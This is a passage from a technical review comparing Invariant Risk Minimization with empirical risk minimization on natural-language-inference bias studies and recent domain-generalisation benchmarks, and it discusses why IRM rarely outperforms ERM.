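Sampling noise inflates the IRMv1 penalty in small environments. In the two-bit problem, colour's instability adds about 0.0018 to the squared gradient of ERM's predictor in each environment. With 3.6 examples per environment, sampling noise alone would give the invariant predictor a squared gradient of about 0.05, nearly 30 times as much. With 629 examples, the noise falls to 0.0003. The hospitals each provide plenty of data, but there are too few of them to reveal many spurious features. Of these five WILDS tasks, only the camera and review tasks have a reasonable number of both environments and examples per environment.

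### Natural biases in pairs of sentences

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first. They started with planted spurious features and moved in steps to natural ones. In a toy version with sentences of a few letters, IRM scored 100% when the planted cue reversed, as the theory predicts, while ERM scored 0%.

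They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on real sentence pairs with an added marker that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2%, IRM 83.5% and a model trained without markers 88.9%, so IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost. ERM lost much less accuracy than in the toy version because the sentences predict the label at least as well as the marker does.

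For the last step, Dranker and colleagues used two biases already present in public datasets. People who wrote contradictions often used words such as "not", so a model can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. Pairs of sentences that share many words are also more likely to be labelled as entailment. Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on only the biased information, then built two environments by sampling examples so that this model correctly labelled 70% of the biased examples in one and 90% in the other.

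The scores below are percentages with standard deviations over five runs (accuracy for the hypothesis bias, and F1, which balances the two classes, for word overlap):

| Bias | Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Bias suggests the right label | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hypothesis | No bias | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 1.3 |
| Hypothesis | Bias suggests the wrong label | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
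| Word overlap | Bias suggests the right label | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 95.4 ± 1.1 |
| Word overlap | No bias | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 83.8 ± 0.5 |
| Word overlap | Bias suggests the wrong label | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM gained 2.5 points where the hypothesis was misleading and lost 6.0 where it was helpful. In a mixture of the two, IRM would have the higher average only if the bias misled on more than 71% of examples. For the cues that Grunenwald and colleagues planted, this threshold ranged from 4% to 36%. The gain for word overlap is smaller than the variation between runs.

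Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by bias. Human annotators disagreed more often about the examples on which the hypothesis was misleading, so no model could be expected to reach 84% on them. IRM also showed no gains on two outside test sets for the same kinds of bias, matching ERM on one and doing worse on the other.

Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did best when the training set was large and the bias was strong and common. With smaller training sets, ERM did better than IRM on both natural biases, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

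The environments in this study all differ in a bias that the experimenters had identified. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the study as treating a dataset's natural genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, as environments, but it contains no such experiment. The benefit was small even though this setup favours IRM. The setup also removes one of IRM's attractions, because a practitioner who can already model the bias could use that model to correct it directly. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite Peyrard and colleagues (2022), who found that invariant training of language models helped more in controlled tests of bias removal than across broad collections of text.

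### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on natural images repeat DomainBed's pattern. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM on PACS. ERM and IRM scored almost the same on photographs (95.9% and 95.8%), but IRM was six points lower on sketches (71.1% against 77.1%). *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller network, ResNet-18, and tested it on the PACS photographs, where ERM scored 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

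*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 78.5% accuracy for IRM on VLCS and 77.5% for ERM. These scores are so close to DomainBed's that they may come from the same baseline runs, in which case they add no new evidence. In 2025 tests by Yoshida and Slavakis, IRMv1 was also slightly ahead on VLCS but slightly behind on PACS.

Pretraining now has a much larger effect than the choice between these objectives. The following ERM results on PACS come from studies with different procedures, so only the large differences mean much:

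| Network | Training | Average accuracy of ERM on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Network frozen | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Whole network fine-tuned | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole network fine-tuned | 85.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Network frozen | 98.6% |

The last figure is from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which fitted an ordinary logistic regression to features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. No method beat it by more than 1.4 points. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks whether better training methods have contributed at all to progress on such benchmarks. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) argues that web-scale training sets may already include the styles that a benchmark holds out, so a sketch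 may not be a new kind of image for these models.

Linear models trained on CLIP features can still fail under distribution shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) tested such models on images from Causal Chambers, a set of laboratory devices whose physical settings researchers can control. Models trained on three source environments by ERM, IRM and GroupDRO all had high errors in the target environment, so IRM failed to generalise even though ERM left room for improvement.

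Results with planted backgrounds are much less uniform. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, gave each method 20 trials on a pretrained ResNet-50. Spawrious consists of computer-generated dogs whose backgrounds change between training and test. Accuracies are in per cent, and the worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy:

| Test set | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
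|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 65.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 89.2 | 23.7 | 84.4 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 | 64.7 | 54.9 | 35.2 |

IRM's large gain over ERM on Waterbirds comes from an unfair comparison, because Medina and colleagues drew ERM's training examples at random and IRM's equally from each environment. Five other methods that also used balanced sampling, by environment or by group, reached between 84.7% and 86.0% on the worst group, although their objectives have little in common. Balanced sampling may therefore explain most of the gain. Measuring how much the invariance penalty added would require an ERM model trained with the same sampling. ERM's worst-group accuracy also varied by 21 points between runs.

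Sampling cannot explain IRM's lower score on the hard version of Spawrious. Three of the methods that sampled in the same way as IRM scored within a point of ERM, while IRM scored almost 13 points below ERM. Either the penalty itself lowered IRM's score, or 20 trials again failed to find a suitable weight for it.

### Accuracy on the line

ERM might also do well because relying on spurious features does not lower accuracy on these tests, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" means that, across many models, higher accuracy on data like the training data usually goes with higher accuracy on the shifted test data. If the more accurate models owed their lead to spurious features that failed on the shifted data, this relationship should weaken or reverse.

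A drop in a spurious feature's reliability favours IRM only if that feature becomes less reliable than the invariant one. In the two-bit problem, suppose colour is right 85% of the time in training and 80% in the test, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both. A predictor that follows colour then scores 80% in the test, while IRM scores 75% even if it learns the invariant predictor as intended.

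Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They proved that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line, the strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears. They audited the leading benchmarks, found that most show this correlation, and concluded that those benchmarks are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change the correlation between a spurious feature and the label.

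Average accuracy can also hide a failure within a single test environment. In the example above, colour indicates the wrong label for a fifth of the test images. On those images, the predictor that follows colour gets every answer wrong, while the one that follows the digit gets 75% right. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding such groups in benchmark test sets. They found groups of related images in which accuracy on the line fails.

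Such a search could also pick up mislabelled images, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the images in their groups share a recognisable meaning, which makes label errors a less likely explanation. Comparing IRM with ERM on these groups would test IRM more directly than another benchmark average would.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

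Poor tuning explains IRM's result on Colored MNIST, but not its results on the rest of DomainBed. Choosing hyperparameters by test-domain validation raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 18 points. On the other six datasets, IRM still averaged 1.8 points below ERM when both were tuned this way.

The invariance penalty vanishes when the network interpolates the training data, which could explain why IRM and ERM often tie. But a penalty with no effect would not make IRM six points worse on sketches or on DomainNet, so in those cases it must have changed what the network learned, perhaps early in training.

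A shortage of environments may partly explain these results. DomainBed models train on two to five environments, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that with so few, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalisation. But two were enough for IRM on Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature, and having hundreds or thousands on some WILDS tasks has not consistently helped.

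*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses an earlier benchmark study's distinction between two types of shift. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, but the process that generates the data is unchanged. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. IRM addresses correlation shift, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed whose environments are likely to affect the correct label for an image.

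There is strong evidence that PACS has a diversity shift. A single linear classifier on CLIP features, trained on three styles, labels the fourth almost perfectly, so the relationship between those features and the label must be nearly the same in all four. This is close to covariate shift, as Ahuja and colleagues suggested for images labelled by people. Weaker networks do badly on sketches mainly because they lack features that work for both sketches and photographs. An invariance penalty cannot supply these features, and it provides little useful comparison when the training styles barely overlap. If CLIP's pretraining data included many sketches, that supports the same explanation, since the weaker networks' training data lacked that coverage.

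The results on camera-trap images are less clear. ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita is only 47.2% in the 2026 mixture-of-experts study, the same as in 2020. Misleading backgrounds, dark or blurred pictures, or unfamiliar viewpoints could be responsible, and average accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proposes more broadly that methods like IRM work well when spurious signals are simple and shift strongly, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but struggle with the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed. This explanation fits the published scores, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation that the paper does not test on DomainBed.

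Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism makes a tie on these benchmarks weak evidence against IRM, but a better benchmark might not show a large advantage. In the sentence-pair study, the experimenters knew the natural bias, built environments that differed in it and tested on examples where it was misleading, yet IRM gained only about two points.
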